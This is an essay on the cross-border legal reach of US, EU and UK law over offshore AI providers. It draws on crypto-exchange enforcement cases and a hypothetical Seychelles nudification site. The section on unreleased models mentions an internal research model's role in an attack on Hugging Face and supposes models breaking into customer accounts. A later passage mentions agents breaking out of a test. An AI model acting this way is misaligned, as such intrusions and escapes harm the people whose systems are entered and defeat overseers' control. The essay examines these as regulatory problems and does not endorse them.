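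Section 2(i) of the Commodity Exchange Act is narrower. It applies the 2010 swaps rules to conduct abroad only if that conduct has a "direct and significant connection with activities in, or effect on," American commerce, or breaks a Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) rule to prevent evasion. The CFTC applies "significant" to a firm's swap activities as a class, so it doesn't have to show that each swap had a significant effect. That reading matters for any business with many small customers, because almost none of its transactions would qualify on its own.

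The clause covers only swaps, so the traders in *BP*, who held futures, invoked it without success. It has also played a smaller part in some crypto cases than one might expect. Willkie's *CFTC Pushes Enforcement on Overseas Crypto Platform* (2021) points out that the consent order against BitMEX did not address section 2(i), although the exchange offered swaps. The same order suggests that a foreign platform cannot safely rely on geoblocking by internet address alone. BitMEX was somewhat aware that Americans could reach the platform through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be somewhere else.

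### Falcon Labs and the location of a customer

All these tests depend on the authority knowing where a customer is. That is easy to determine for a person with a laptop in Ohio, but harder for a company registered in the Cayman Islands and run from Chicago.

The CFTC's *In the Matter of Falcon Labs Ltd* (2024) concerned customers of this kind. Falcon Labs, a Seychelles company, gave professional traders access to crypto exchanges, including Binance, through a product called Edge. It opened a main account at an exchange in its own name and created a sub-account for each customer. The customer deposited money with Falcon Labs as security and traded derivatives directly on the exchange, which generally didn't know who the customer was.

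The Commodity Exchange Act requires a firm that takes orders for futures or swaps, and accepts money to back them, to register as a "futures commission merchant". Falcon Labs had not registered. The order covers October 2021 to 27 March 2023 and finds that the firm served customers in the US. The CFTC counted some companies incorporated abroad among these customers because they were "operated and controlled by U.S.-based trading firms". It described the case as its first against an intermediary for this kind of violation.

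Falcon Labs settled on 13 May 2024 without admitting or denying the findings. It gave up $1,179,008 in net fees and paid a penalty of $589,504, which the CFTC had reduced because the firm cooperated. In June 2023, after the CFTC's complaint against Binance described sub-accounts of this kind, the firm had begun requiring customers to say where they were incorporated, where they had their principal place of business, where their ultimate owners were, and where the people controlling the account worked. About half of Edge's customers had to leave. Some of them had inactive accounts or refused to answer, so this doesn't mean that half were American.

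Commissioner Pham voted for the settlement but rejected its reasoning in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Caroline D. Pham on Novel U.S. Location Test* (Pham, 2024). She argued that the CFTC had turned those four facts about a customer into a new legal test that appears nowhere in the Act. For nearly 40 years, she said, the agency's rules on foreign futures had depended on where a broker physically offered or sold the product. She argued that the agency could not use a settlement to create a test that could force scores of foreign firms to register, because such a test needed a public rulemaking with notice and a chance to comment. She would have relied on the simpler fact that Falcon Labs had sales staff in the United States, though the published order doesn't mention any.

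The order contains no explicit test. The four facts appear only in its description of Falcon Labs' new identity checks, and Cleary Gottlieb's *Falcon Labs* (2024) also observes that the order doesn't set out its cross-border analysis. But the finding about foreign companies under American control requires some way of looking past where a company is registered, so Pham was right that the CFTC was using one. Her complaint about novelty needs a qualification. According to Cleary Gottlieb, the CFTC had used principal place of business and beneficial ownership in its swaps guidance since 2013, although it dropped beneficial ownership from the main definition in 2020. Applying such factors to a broker's customers was new, since the agency had usually located them by residence or place of incorporation. The objection about procedure is the hardest to answer. Lofchie, in *Crypto Firm Settles CFTC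 Charges for Failing to Register as an FCM*, called the case the embodiment of "regulation by enforcement".

The look-through has had little support since. A settled order is not a precedent in any federal court. In May 2025, when Pham was acting chair, CFTC staff issued a letter about a trading firm organised in the Bahamas. McDermott Will & Emery's *CFTC Staff Letter 25-14* explains that the staff treated the firm as foreign because its officers ran it from the Bahamas, even though it had traders and servers in the US and licensed technology. Mondo Visione's *CFTC Staff Issues Interpretation Regarding Certain Cross-Border Definitions* (2025) reprints the agency's announcement, which limits the conclusion to the facts presented. Katten's *Confirming a Negative* nonetheless told derivatives firms that they could "breathe a little easier". The letter and the *Binance* ruling treat American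 servers differently because the court was deciding where a trade took place, while the staff were deciding where a company was located.

The same problem will come up with companies that resell access to AI models. A reseller holds the account with the developer, much as Falcon Labs held the account with the exchange, and the developer may never learn who is using the model. If a customer counts as located where it is registered, an American business can set up a foreign shell company and keep its reseller outside American law. Basing location on the business behind the shell would prevent this, but every reseller would have to investigate its customers. An agency that wants this stricter test should get it from the legislature or a formal rulemaking. American courts have been less likely to accept an agency's own reading of an unclear statute since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) ended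 deference to such readings.

### Whether an American court can try the provider

A US court also needs personal jurisdiction, or power over the particular defendant. If a company is based outside the state, it must have enough contact with the state, the claim must arise from or relate to that contact, and it must be fair to try the case there. For wrongs committed at a distance, courts such as the Ninth Circuit look for an intentional act, expressly aimed at the state, that causes harm the defendant knows someone will suffer there.

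Disputes involving websites have mostly been over the "expressly aimed" requirement. In *Briskin v. Shopify, Inc.* (2025), a Californian used his phone to buy something from an online shop. Shopify, a Canadian company, supplied the checkout page without showing its name. He alleged that Shopify installed tracking cookies on his phone, collected his personal data and profited from it. Shopify argued that it did business everywhere without aiming at any particular place, and that only 8% of its merchants were in California.

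The Ninth Circuit had accepted a similar argument five years earlier in *AMA Multimedia v. Wanat*, where it found no American jurisdiction over a foreign pornography site because the market for adult content was global. In *Briskin* it overruled that decision. An interactive platform now expressly aims at a state if its contacts there are its "own choice and not 'random, isolated, or fortuitous'", even if it treats every other state the same way. Shopify had chosen to put its software on Briskin's phone, which it allegedly knew was in California.

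This is a large change for AI providers, since most of them offer the same product worldwide. A site that only displays information still has a defence, because the court kept its older requirement of "something more" than being accessible. A provider that doesn't know where its users are also has a defence, though few companies that take card payments could claim not to know.

According to Bloomberg Law's *Shopify En Banc Loss Opens Courthouse Doors for E-Commerce Cases*, many other federal appeals courts still require conduct aimed specifically at the state. After Vermont sued Meta over harm to young users, the company asked the Supreme Court to decide a closely related issue, whether a "forum-agnostic 'business model'" can establish jurisdiction (SCOTUSblog, *Meta Platforms, Inc. v. Vermont*). The Court declined to hear the case on 26 May 2026 (Whitehurst, 2026, *Supreme Court lets Vermont’s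 Meta lawsuit proceed*). Refusing to hear an appeal doesn't endorse the lower court's ruling, so the disagreement among the courts remains.

A federal agency can reach a foreign provider more easily than a state can. If a foreign defendant is not subject to the courts of any single state, Rule 4(k)(2) of the federal civil procedure rules lets a court add up the defendant's contacts with the whole country. Congress may be able to go further. In *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a statute that gave courts power over two foreign bodies in terrorism cases, because the statute tied that power to conduct involving the US and to sensitive matters of foreign policy. Cleary Gottlieb's *U.S. Supreme Court Rules On Fifth Amendment Due Process Analysis* (2025) notes that the Court declined to define the outer limits of such power. The reasoning in *Fuld* could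 plausibly support an AI statute on biological weapons, but it would give weaker support to one on misleading chatbot advertisements.

### Europe's data law counts people, and its AI law counts markets

Article 3(2) of the GDPR covers firms with no establishment in the EU if they process the personal data of people who are in the EU and the processing relates to one of two activities:

- offering goods or services to those people, whether or not they pay; or
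- monitoring their behaviour, as far as it takes place in the EU.

Under a recital to the GDPR, an offer requires signs that the firm envisages serving people in the EU, such as prices in a European currency. An accessible website is not enough. Monitoring includes tracking people online to build profiles of them. In the Clearview AI case, a British tribunal extended the equivalent UK rule to a firm whose customers do the monitoring.

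The test is whether a company offers anything to Europeans or monitors them, regardless of where its servers are or how much of their data it holds. A laboratory abroad that scraped millions of photographs of Europeans to train a model, and sold that model only in Asia, would have a good argument that the GDPR doesn't apply to it, because training a model on people's photographs is hard to describe as monitoring their behaviour.

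Whether the EU's AI Act reaches a provider abroad depends mainly on whether the provider supplies the EU market. Article 2 covers a provider anywhere in the world that places an AI system or a general-purpose AI model on that market, or puts a system into service in the EU. "Placing on the market" means making something available there for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free of charge. A company that gives away model weights to promote its paid services can therefore be covered.

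Article 2 also covers a foreign provider or deployer "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". Suppose a German employer sends job applications to a contractor in India, which ranks them with an AI system and returns the list. The employer uses the system's output in Germany, although nobody has sold the system there. The article doesn't require the provider to have intended this use. Only a recital mentions intention, which gives a provider an argument if a customer unexpectedly forwards output to Europe.

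The output clause also applies only to AI systems, such as a finished chatbot or hiring tool. General-purpose models are covered only when they are placed on the EU market. A developer can try to avoid the law by excluding the EU in its licence, as Meta did for some of its Llama models. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU and another company builds the model into a system for sale there, that second company counts as the model's provider. The law then applies to a company that probably knows much less about how the model was made.

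### Models that never leave the laboratory

A developer may run its most powerful model for months before releasing it, or never release it at all. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that such a model may still fall under the AI Act. She begins with the July attack on Hugging Face, in which, according to OpenAI's technical report, an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role". Whether the Act covers such models will matter more as laboratories use AI to develop the next generation of AI, since that work often happens entirely in-house.

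The text of the Act favours the developers. A provider is someone who places a model on the market, and a developer that is the only user of its model has not supplied it to anybody. Article 2(8) also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market.

The case for coverage rests largely on recital 97. Under it, the duties for models should not apply to a developer's own model used for "purely internal processes" if those processes are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and people's rights are not affected. By implication, the duties do apply if either condition is not met. A laboratory may fail the first condition if it uses an unreleased model to build or run a product it sells in Europe, and the second if its model breaks into European customers' accounts. The Commission adopts much of this reading in its guidelines, which treat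 internal use that is essential for providing a product or service to third parties as an example of placing a model on the market.

Recitals explain a law but cannot override its articles, and the Commission's guidelines don't bind the EU's Court of Justice. The argument for coverage seems reasonable where an in-house model supports a product already on sale. It is much weaker for a model still being tested, and the Hugging Face attack happened during testing. A developer could also argue that a model running in San Francisco for staff there has no connection with the Union *market*, however dangerous it is. A legislature that wants to cover in-house models should say so in an article.

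### Britain's test of links

The Online Safety Act, as passed in 2023, regulates search services, services on which users can encounter each other's content, and services that publish pornography themselves. It covers a foreign service of these kinds only if the service has "links with the United Kingdom". A service has such links if it has a significant number of UK users, or if UK users are one of its target markets.

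The law can reach user-to-user and search services by a third route, which applies if people in Britain can use the service and there are reasonable grounds to believe that its content presents a material risk of significant harm to people there. A forum with 40 British members could qualify if it encouraged them to kill themselves. Parliament did not extend this route to services that publish their own pornography.

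The Act doesn't define a "significant number" of UK users, and Ofcom has not set a figure. Ofcom can therefore act against small services, but a small provider can dispute whether it has enough UK users to be covered. Providers usually try to avoid the Act by geoblocking the UK, which can remove most of their UK users and is evidence that Britain is not a target market.

### A Seychelles image generator

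Suppose a company registered in the Seychelles runs a website that turns ordinary photographs into nude pictures. It has 40,000 users in the US, 9,000 in the EU and 3,000 in the UK. It rents servers in Virginia but has no offices in the US, the EU or the UK. It charges in dollars and euros, records each user's country, and promises to delete uploaded photographs but secretly keeps them.

The broken promise is deceptive, and the FTC can satisfy both conditions of its statute's foreign clause because subscribers in the US suffer the injury and the company keeps the photographs in Virginia. A private plaintiff who relies on a statute with no foreign clause has a harder case. Customers paid from their homes in the US and the service ran on computers there, which closely resembles the two steps in *Binance*. But the company has a registered home, and it could cite *BP* if it designed the service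 and made its decisions abroad.

Section 2(i) doesn't apply because the company sells no swaps. If Congress copied the section's wording into an AI statute, the company's connection with American commerce would be direct. Whether it was *significant* would depend on whether a court looked at this site alone or at nudification services as a class.

A federal court could count all 40,000 American users and the rented servers, so the FTC should be able to establish personal jurisdiction easily. A state's case depends on its size and location. If the users are spread in proportion to population, California has about 4,600 of them and Vermont about 75. California could rely on *Briskin*. Vermont could cite a Supreme Court case, *Keeton v. Hustler* (1984), in which less than 1% of a magazine's circulation was enough, but the company would argue that its 75 users there are a matter of chance.

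Prices in euros are good evidence of an offer to people in the EU, so the GDPR covers what the company does with its European users' data. It may not protect the women in the photographs, because the offering condition refers to people who receive the offer, and nobody offered them anything. A regulator would argue that handling their pictures is part of serving the European users who uploaded them. That argument fails if an American user uploads a picture of a woman in Lyon.

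The AI Act avoids the difficulty because it regulates the system. The company supplies its system to users in the EU, who use the output there, so the EU's new ban on nudification apps applies to the company.

The law's reach is least clear in Britain. The company's 3,000 British users are about 6% of its users in the three markets, but only one in every 23,000 people in Britain. Its prices are in dollars and euros, which suggests that Britain is not a target. Ofcom would probably consider 3,000 users significant, and it has already fined the provider of Undress.cc, but the company has a credible argument that the law doesn't reach it in Britain, which it lacks in the other two markets.

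| Test | What it counts | Result | How the company could escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, foreign-conduct clause | Injury or material conduct in the US | Covered on both grounds | Leave American users *and* servers |
| US statute with no foreign clause | Where the conduct it focuses on took place | Probably covered, but open to dispute | Move servers, accept orders abroad |
| Section 2(i) | Direct and significant connection, for swaps only | Not applicable; uncertain if copied for AI | Stay small, if courts judge each firm alone |
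| US personal jurisdiction | Contacts that the company chose | Yes for the FTC and California; doubtful for Vermont | Geoblock |
| GDPR Article 3(2) | Offers to people in the EU, or monitoring | Covers users; uncertain for people pictured | Stop serving the EU |
| AI Act Article 2 | Supply to the Union market, or output used there | Covered | Stop serving the EU and keep output out |
| Online Safety Act | Significant number of UK users, or target market | Probably covered | Geoblock |

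### Where a new statute would have to reach further

Legal reach is seldom the main obstacle to governing a service with thousands of users in a country. The Seychelles company would have to abandon nearly all its customers to escape these laws, and a new act meant only to "cover offshore providers" would mostly repeat existing law. The gaps are smaller and differ from one harm to another.

American law already covers deceptive AI products from abroad, and extending the FTC's clause past September 2027 would be more useful than a new prohibition. Existing laws also cover intrusions by AI agents across borders. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act protects computers abroad if their use affects American commerce or communications, and Britain's Computer Misuse Act applies to an attacker overseas who targets a computer in Britain. Intent is hard to establish under these laws when an AI agent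 carries out the intrusion, but that is equally true in domestic cases.

Britain's law on sexual images needs a modest extension. A nudification site with 50 British users might not have enough to count as a significant number, yet each user could humiliate several classmates. Parliament could pass a short amendment applying the material-risk route to sites that publish their own pornography. For personal data, European law does not cover a developer that collects people's photographs without offering them anything, and it may not cover the person shown in a photograph that somebody else uploads. To close both gaps, the law would have to protect people in the EU regardless of who the customer is.

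Regulating dangerous capabilities requires the largest extension of the law's reach, because nearly every test above depends on a sale, a user or an injury, and an unreleased model may have none of them. A legislature could claim authority over any model that poses a serious risk to its population, but it would then be regulating laboratories that have no other connection to the country. It could more easily require any developer that sells a model in the country to meet safety duties for its unreleased models too. That would cover the largest American and Chinese developers, which want European and British customers, but not a laboratory that sells nothing in the country.

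## What enforcing old law did to offshore crypto exchanges

Even when a law forbids the harm and applies to the provider, the provider may ignore it. Many crypto exchanges registered in places such as the Seychelles and served Americans over the internet while ignoring American rules. From 2020, the US government pursued several of the largest exchanges under statutes that never mention crypto.

The United States relied mainly on two laws. The Commodity Exchange Act requires platforms for trading futures or swaps to register with the CFTC. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 requires financial firms to guard against money laundering, including by checking customers' identities, and makes wilful failure to do so a crime. Congress wrote the rule on swap platforms in 2010, a year after bitcoin appeared, but in response to the banking crisis. Congress passed no major crypto statute until July 2025,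 so these cases are a fair test of the view that enforcement should come first.

### BitMEX

Arthur Hayes, Ben Delo and Samuel Reed incorporated the company behind BitMEX in the Seychelles in June 2014 and opened the exchange that November. Customers deposited bitcoin and bet on crypto prices with up to 100 times the money they had put in. They needed only an email address to open an account. Hayes had told Delo before the launch that this would do "until we feel significant pressure to do otherwise", according to the CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and Civil Monetary Penalties* (2020).

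The complaint, filed on 1 October 2020, describes a company that was offshore mainly on paper. BitMEX had never had an employee in the Seychelles. About half its staff worked in the US, including at least 56 people in San Francisco and nine in New York. Reed worked mostly from Wisconsin and Massachusetts. The CFTC counted at least 85,000 accounts with a US connection, which had deposited bitcoin worth more than $11 billion.

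BitMEX said it blocked US residents, but the CFTC used the company's own records to argue that BitMEX knew many were still trading. Delo and Reed regularly received emails about new accounts opened by US customers. Staff kept a dashboard of accounts from countries that BitMEX supposedly excluded, and deleted some of those customers' records after the customers had withdrawn their money. Delo changed one prominent American's recorded location to Canada. That customer had brought in 1,336 other accounts through a paid referral scheme.

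On the day the CFTC sued, federal prosecutors in New York announced Bank Secrecy Act charges against the three founders and Gregory Dwyer, the company's first employee. The authorities arrested Reed in Massachusetts. Delo flew from Britain to surrender in March 2021, and Hayes surrendered in Hawaii a few weeks later. All four pleaded guilty in 2022 and received probation.

BitMEX settled with the CFTC first. The order of 10 August 2021 required it to pay $100 million. Payments to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) could count for up to half of that. The CFTC's *Federal Court Orders BitMEX to Pay $100 Million* (2021) reports that BitMEX certified it had checked the identity of every active user and blocked all Americans. It had also closed its US operations apart from a few technical staff. The agency thanked regulators in Hong Kong, Bermuda and the Seychelles for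 their help. In May 2022 the founders agreed to pay another $10 million each, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court Orders BitMEX’s Three Co-Founders to Pay* (2022).

BitMEX announced its identity checks in August 2020, about seven weeks before the lawsuit but more than a year after news of a CFTC investigation broke in July 2019, so the timing doesn't show that the change was voluntary. After the charges, the company moved its deadline for customers forward from February 2021 to November 2020.

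The criminal case against the company itself took much longer. BitMEX pleaded guilty in July 2024, and in January 2025 a judge sentenced it to a $100 million fine and two years' probation.

The civil case was a weak financial deterrent. BitMEX had earned more than $1 billion in fees by the time the CFTC sued, so the civil penalties on the company and its founders came to at most 13% of its revenue. Some of those fees came from customers outside the US, whom the company could have served without breaking US rules. Even so, an owner who considered only the money might well have made the same choice again.

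### What Binance knew about its American customers

Binance opened in July 2017 and became the world's largest crypto exchange. The CFTC alleged in a complaint of 27 March 2023 that Binance did nothing in its first two years to keep Americans off the platform (Fortune, 2023). In 2019, Binance changed its terms to exclude Americans and helped launch a separate American exchange, Binance.US. The CFTC alleged that Americans continued to trade on the main exchange with Binance's encouragement.

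Much of the evidence again came from inside Binance. By June 2020, 17.8% of its customers were still in the US and produced 22% of its revenue, according to CoinGeek's account of the complaint. Binance's founder and chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, told employees to relabel some American users as "UNKWN", as Protos' *CFTC lawsuit against Binance claims CZ traded against users* reports. Binance's website carried a guide to VPNs, and the CFTC alleged that the company told American customers to use VPNs to hide their location. When another firm asked Binance to undergo a compliance audit, one of Binance's anti-money-laundering officers wrote that he had no confidence in its geoblocking, according to The Block's *CFTC's complaint against Binance seeks permanent trading and registration bans*.

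Binance had a strong commercial reason to keep these customers. In October 2020 an employee told Zhao that one Chicago trading firm accounted for 12% of the exchange's volume. According to Fortune (2023), Zhao replied by saying to make sure the firm wasn't connecting from an American internet address. Large trading firms stand ready to buy and sell all day, so losing one can make an exchange worse for its other users.

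### Dividing $4.3 billion

Binance settled with four US authorities on 21 November 2023. Each announced its own figure:

| Authority | What it enforced | Amount announced |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | Bank Secrecy Act, licensing of money transmitters, sanctions | $4.3 billion |
| FinCEN | Bank Secrecy Act | $3.4 billion |
| CFTC | Commodity Exchange Act | $2.7 billion |
| Office of Foreign Assets Control | Sanctions | $0.97 billion |

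These figures add up to about $11.4 billion, but Binance owed only about $4.3 billion in total because the authorities credited payments it made to other agencies. The Justice Department's amount was made up of $2.5 billion in forfeited money and a $1.8 billion fine. The CFTC's was a $1.35 billion penalty plus the surrender of $1.35 billion in fees. Comparing enforcement records without checking for such credits can count the same money more than once.

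Besides the payment, the settlement required Binance to leave the US market completely and accept two independent monitors, outside firms that inspect its compliance. One reports to the Justice Department for three years and the other to FinCEN for five.

Zhao resigned and pleaded guilty to failing to maintain an effective anti-money-laundering programme. Prosecutors asked for three years in prison, but the judge gave him four months and a $50 million fine. Estimates put his fortune at $33 billion or more, so the fine was at most about 0.15% of it. Losing control of his company and going to prison were much more serious penalties than the fine.

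### Did Binance change?

Binance now employs more than 1,500 compliance staff, by its own count. But news emerged in September 2026 that federal prosecutors were investigating whether it had knowingly let through money linked to Iran. *Binance Is Under Federal Investigation Over Iran Sanctions Again* (Daodu, 2026) explains that the investigation followed a government claim to $61 million held in ten crypto wallets. Prosecutors say that two Chinese companies used Binance accounts to move the proceeds of Iranian oil sales, as part of a network that handled more than $1.5 billion.

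Binance denies wrongdoing and is not a defendant in the forfeiture case. It says it removed one of the companies in January 2026, after a review traced about $126 million through several intermediate wallets to wallets linked to Iran. In October the Justice Department confirmed that it was also reviewing whether Binance had complied with the 2023 settlement, according to FintecDaily's *币安遭美国审查是否违反和解协议 或面临巨额罚款* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of a Bloomberg report. The department had brought no charges. A separate report on 1 December said Binance was slow to dismiss an executive whom federal drug trafficking investigations had flagged. Company records show it knew of some suspicious transactions before it dismissed him and referred its findings to the Justice Department, according to International Business Times' *Binance Delayed Firing Executive Flagged in Federal Drug Trafficking Investigations*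 (2026).

If the Iran allegations are true, the settlement worked better at keeping Americans off the exchange than at keeping sanctioned money out. An exchange can block most Americans with identity checks and geoblocking, but detecting sanctioned money that has passed through several other wallets requires continual investigation, and a firm can have 1,500 people working on it and still miss some. The monitor makes the government more likely to find such failures, so a new investigation may partly be a sign that the settlement is working.

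### KuCoin, OKX and Polymarket

KuCoin, another exchange run through a Seychelles company, opened in 2017. Federal prosecutors and the CFTC brought cases against it in March 2024. It had about 1.5 million registered users in the US and had earned about $184.5 million in fees from them. In January 2025 it pleaded guilty to operating an unlicensed money transmitting business, agreed to pay more than $297 million, and promised to stay out of the US for at least two years. Its two founders, who had remained abroad, gave up their roles in the company, and in return prosecutors agreed to eventually drop the charges against them.

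OKX officially excluded Americans from 2017 but kept courting them, particularly large trading firms. One employee advised a US customer to enter a random country when opening an account. In February 2025 OKX's Seychelles company pleaded guilty to the same offence as KuCoin and agreed to pay more than $504 million. Two months later OKX opened an American exchange headquartered in California.

Polymarket lets people bet on events such as elections. It operated from New York without a licence, and the CFTC treated its contracts as swaps. In January 2022, about a year and a half after it opened, it agreed to pay $1.4 million and close the markets that broke the rules. It then blocked American users and kept operating abroad. During the 2024 presidential election it handled more than $3 billion in bets on the winner, and shortly afterwards the FBI searched the home of its founder, Shayne Coplan.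 In July 2025 the government ended its investigations without charges, and Polymarket bought a small CFTC-licensed exchange, which it used to return to the US.

### FTX collapsed before the CFTC sued

Sam Bankman-Fried founded FTX in 2019 and later moved it to the Bahamas. He lent billions of dollars in customer deposits to his own trading firm, and FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022. The CFTC sued a month later. In August 2024 a court ordered FTX to pay $12.7 billion, of which $8.7 billion was restitution and $4 billion was surrendered gains.

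The FTX order makes up about 74% of the record $17.1 billion that the CFTC reported for fiscal year 2024, and the sums ordered from Binance and Zhao bring the share to about 91%. That total is therefore a poor measure of how much misconduct the agency stopped that year. FTX's bankruptcy managers had recovered much of the money by tracing and selling assets, and the court order gave the CFTC's claim a lower priority than customers' own claims.

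FTX is a serious problem for the argument that old law was enough. Fraud was already illegal, so a regulator with unlimited staff and perfect evidence could have won a case before the collapse. But no American regulator had the right to routinely inspect the books of FTX's Bahamian exchange, because FTX had never registered the exchange with one. Behnam, the CFTC's chair, told Congress in December 2022 that his agency also had no general authority to supervise ordinary purchases and sales of crypto.

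One of FTX's American affiliates owned LedgerX, a derivatives exchange that the CFTC supervised. LedgerX kept its customers' money separate and stayed solvent when the rest of the group failed. The comparison is imperfect because LedgerX was small and had its own management before FTX bought it, but it suggests that FTX's customers needed inspections of the exchange more than another ban on stealing deposits. Congress would have had to pass a law to create that enforcement power.

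### How long each case took

The delays below run from when each platform began serving Americans, usually its launch, to the first public federal case against it.

| Case | Delay | Sum | Main leverage | Change in conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitMEX | 5.9 years | $130 million in civil penalties; $100 million criminal fine never paid | Founders and staff in the US | Checked identities and blocked Americans |
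| Binance | 5.7 years | $4.3 billion, plus Zhao's penalties | Criminal charges against company and founder | Left the US and accepted monitors |
| KuCoin | About 6.5 years | $297 million | Criminal charges | Left the US; founders stepped down |
| OKX | About 7 years | $504 million | Criminal charges; wish for an American licence | Returned with a licensed exchange |
| Polymarket | About 1.5 years | $1.4 million | Founder and business in New York | Blocked Americans, then returned through a licensed exchange |
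| FTX | 3.5 years | $12.7 billion from a bankrupt estate | None used before the collapse | None before the collapse |

The four large exchanges that survived operated for more than six years on average before facing a federal case. Lawyers quoted by Mondaq thought the only remarkable things about the charges against BitMEX were its size and how long it had run without attracting enforcement. Polymarket's case came much sooner, perhaps because the company was small and its business was in New York.

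The table leaves out offshore exchanges that no American agency has pursued, so it makes enforcement look more certain than it was. The delays also include the time agencies spent investigating in private. Even so, a six-year delay would matter greatly for AI, because a provider could release several generations of models before the first lawsuit.

### What made the exchanges comply

The threat of losing money was probably not enough on its own to make exchanges comply. Suppose an exchange expects to lose its American fees and pay a fine if the government brings an effective case, and otherwise to keep the fees. The cost of compliance in the earlier formula is then the fees it gives up. Breaking the law is unprofitable only if the chance of an effective case is greater than the fees divided by the sum of the fees and the fine.

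OKX paid about $505 million in total, including a forfeiture of about $420 million, roughly its fees from Americans. That total would have deterred it only if the chance of an effective case exceeded 83%. The same calculation gives 62% for KuCoin and about 31% for Binance, using the $1.35 billion in fees that the CFTC ordered Binance to surrender. These estimates treat all fees as profit and leave out both prison and the advantage of having the money for years before paying.

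Samuel Lim, Binance's former chief compliance officer, thought the risk of prison was more serious than the risk of a fine. In an October 2020 chat quoted by Protos, he wrote "US users = CFTC = civil case can pay fine and settle", followed by "no KYC = BSA act = criminal case, have to go jail". (KYC, "know your customer", means identity checks, and BSA is the Bank Secrecy Act.) One officer's chat can't establish what motivated the whole company, but it is unusually direct evidence of how a regulated firm ranked the threats.

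The BitMEX case fits his account, since two of its founders were US citizens and Reed lived in the country. Binance is harder to explain by arrest alone, because Zhao lived in the United Arab Emirates, which has no extradition treaty with the US, and flew to Seattle to plead guilty. KuCoin's founders had not appeared in person before an American judge when their company settled. Still, people charged while abroad may have to avoid any country that would extradite them, and banks may refuse to deal with them.

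Dollar banking gave US authorities less leverage than one might expect. Hayes told investors in 2015 that dealing only in bitcoin helped shield BitMEX from regulation. But the exchange still needed to pay American staff and suppliers, and it lied to a bank about a subsidiary's purpose to move millions of dollars through the US financial system, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *Global Cryptocurrency Exchange BitMEX Fined $100 Million For Violating Bank Secrecy Act*. The lie became part of the criminal case against the exchange. An AI service that takes card payments depends on banks much more than BitMEX did.

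What the firms did after settling seems to have depended on how much they wanted American customers. OKX and Polymarket wanted them enough to acquire licences, while BitMEX and KuCoin could survive without them and left. Either result may be acceptable to a regulator that wants to protect its own residents. But if the harm falls on people who aren't the provider's customers, such as the women pictured on a nudification site, driving the provider out of the market doesn't stop it.

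### Where the customers went

BitMEX's customers withdrew tens of thousands of bitcoins within days of the charges. Many traders had good alternatives abroad, including Binance. The CFTC later alleged that Binance's monthly derivatives revenue rose from $63 million in August 2020 to $1.14 billion in May 2021, and that Americans held about 16% of its accounts at the start of that period. Much of the growth came from a boom in crypto prices, and nobody has traced how many of the new customers came from BitMEX. But Americans kept trading offshore after the BitMEX case, and Binance, the next market leader, was breaking the same rules.

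Binance's share of ordinary crypto trading fell from about 55% in early 2023 to about 34% that September, according to the data firm CCData. It is hard to tell how much of this fall enforcement caused, because Binance ended a popular offer of free bitcoin trading in March, the same month that the CFTC sued. The $4.3 billion settlement came two months after the September figure. In the day after the settlement, customers withdrew about $1 billion of the more than $65 billion held on the exchange.

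None of these figures measures how many Americans stopped using foreign exchanges, because a customer in Texas with a VPN can appear in the data as a customer in Canada. The best evidence that exchanges removed Americans is therefore the identity checks they adopted, rather than their trading shares. Even those checks can miss an American who trades through a foreign company, a problem the CFTC encountered again in *Falcon Labs*.

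### "Regulation by enforcement"

The crypto industry's main objection is that agencies made new rules by suing people. Firms get advance warning of a published rule and a chance to comment on it, but a firm that is sued learns the agency's interpretation after it has acted. If the firm settles, no court decides whether that interpretation was right. BitMEX, Binance, KuCoin, OKX and Polymarket all settled or pleaded guilty.

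In a statement quoted by Fortune (2020), BitMEX said it had always tried to comply with US laws "as those laws were understood at the time". Its co-founder Ben Delo later called the Bank Secrecy Act an "obscure, antiquated law", according to NewsBTC.

The objection is partly right about BitMEX's first months. Hayes told investors in March 2015 that bitcoin derivatives were "completely unregulated worldwide" and that he expected guidance from the CFTC later that year. That guidance came in September, when the agency settled a case against a firm for running an unregistered platform for bitcoin options and swaps. The CFTC says Hayes recognised that this would affect BitMEX. By the end of 2017, two established Chicago exchanges were offering bitcoin futures under the agency's supervision, so a bitcoin derivatives business could operate lawfully. The lawsuit against BitMEX came about five years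 after the first warning.

Binance has an even weaker claim to surprise, because Lim's messages about the CFTC and prison show that it knew the rule and expected to avoid it. The Mondaq lawyers likewise thought the BitMEX charges made no new law.

The objection is much stronger where lawyers reasonably disagreed about the rule. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) spent years suing firms over which crypto tokens were securities while refusing a request for new rules from Coinbase, a large American exchange. In January 2025 a federal appeals court held that the SEC had not adequately explained its refusal. *Falcon Labs* also belongs in this group, because the CFTC used an unfamiliar way of deciding where customers were located in reaching that settlement.

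An authority applying old law to AI can draw the same distinction. A company that secretly keeps photographs it promised to delete doesn't need a new rule to know that it is deceiving customers, but a laboratory whose agents break out of a test has much less warning of what public nuisance law requires. In the second case, the authority should publish guidance before it sues, or at least seek a court order about future conduct before seeking large penalties for past conduct.

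### The pardons and dropped cases

On 27 March 2025 President Trump pardoned Hayes, Delo, Reed and Dwyer, along with the company that owned BitMEX. The company had not yet paid its $100 million criminal fine, which was due within hours, according to The Intercept's *Trump Just Pardoned … a Corporation?* (2025). Former officials and scholars knew of no earlier full pardon for a corporation. Trump pardoned Zhao on 21 October, according to the Justice Department's *Clemency Grants by President Donald J. Trump (2025-Present)* (2025). TheWrap's *President Trump Pardons Binance Co-Founder Changpeng Zhao* quotes the White House press secretary as saying that "the Biden administration's war on crypto is over".

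By early April 2025, the government had also halted or dropped 14 cases against crypto companies, according to a count by the advocacy group Public Citizen reported in The Intercept. The SEC dropped its separate suit against Binance in May. The administration cut enforcement units at the CFTC, the SEC and the Justice Department, as Fortune (2025) reported. Fortune also noted that World Liberty Financial, a crypto business of the president's family, had reportedly worked with Zhao and Binance, which alarmed ethics experts.

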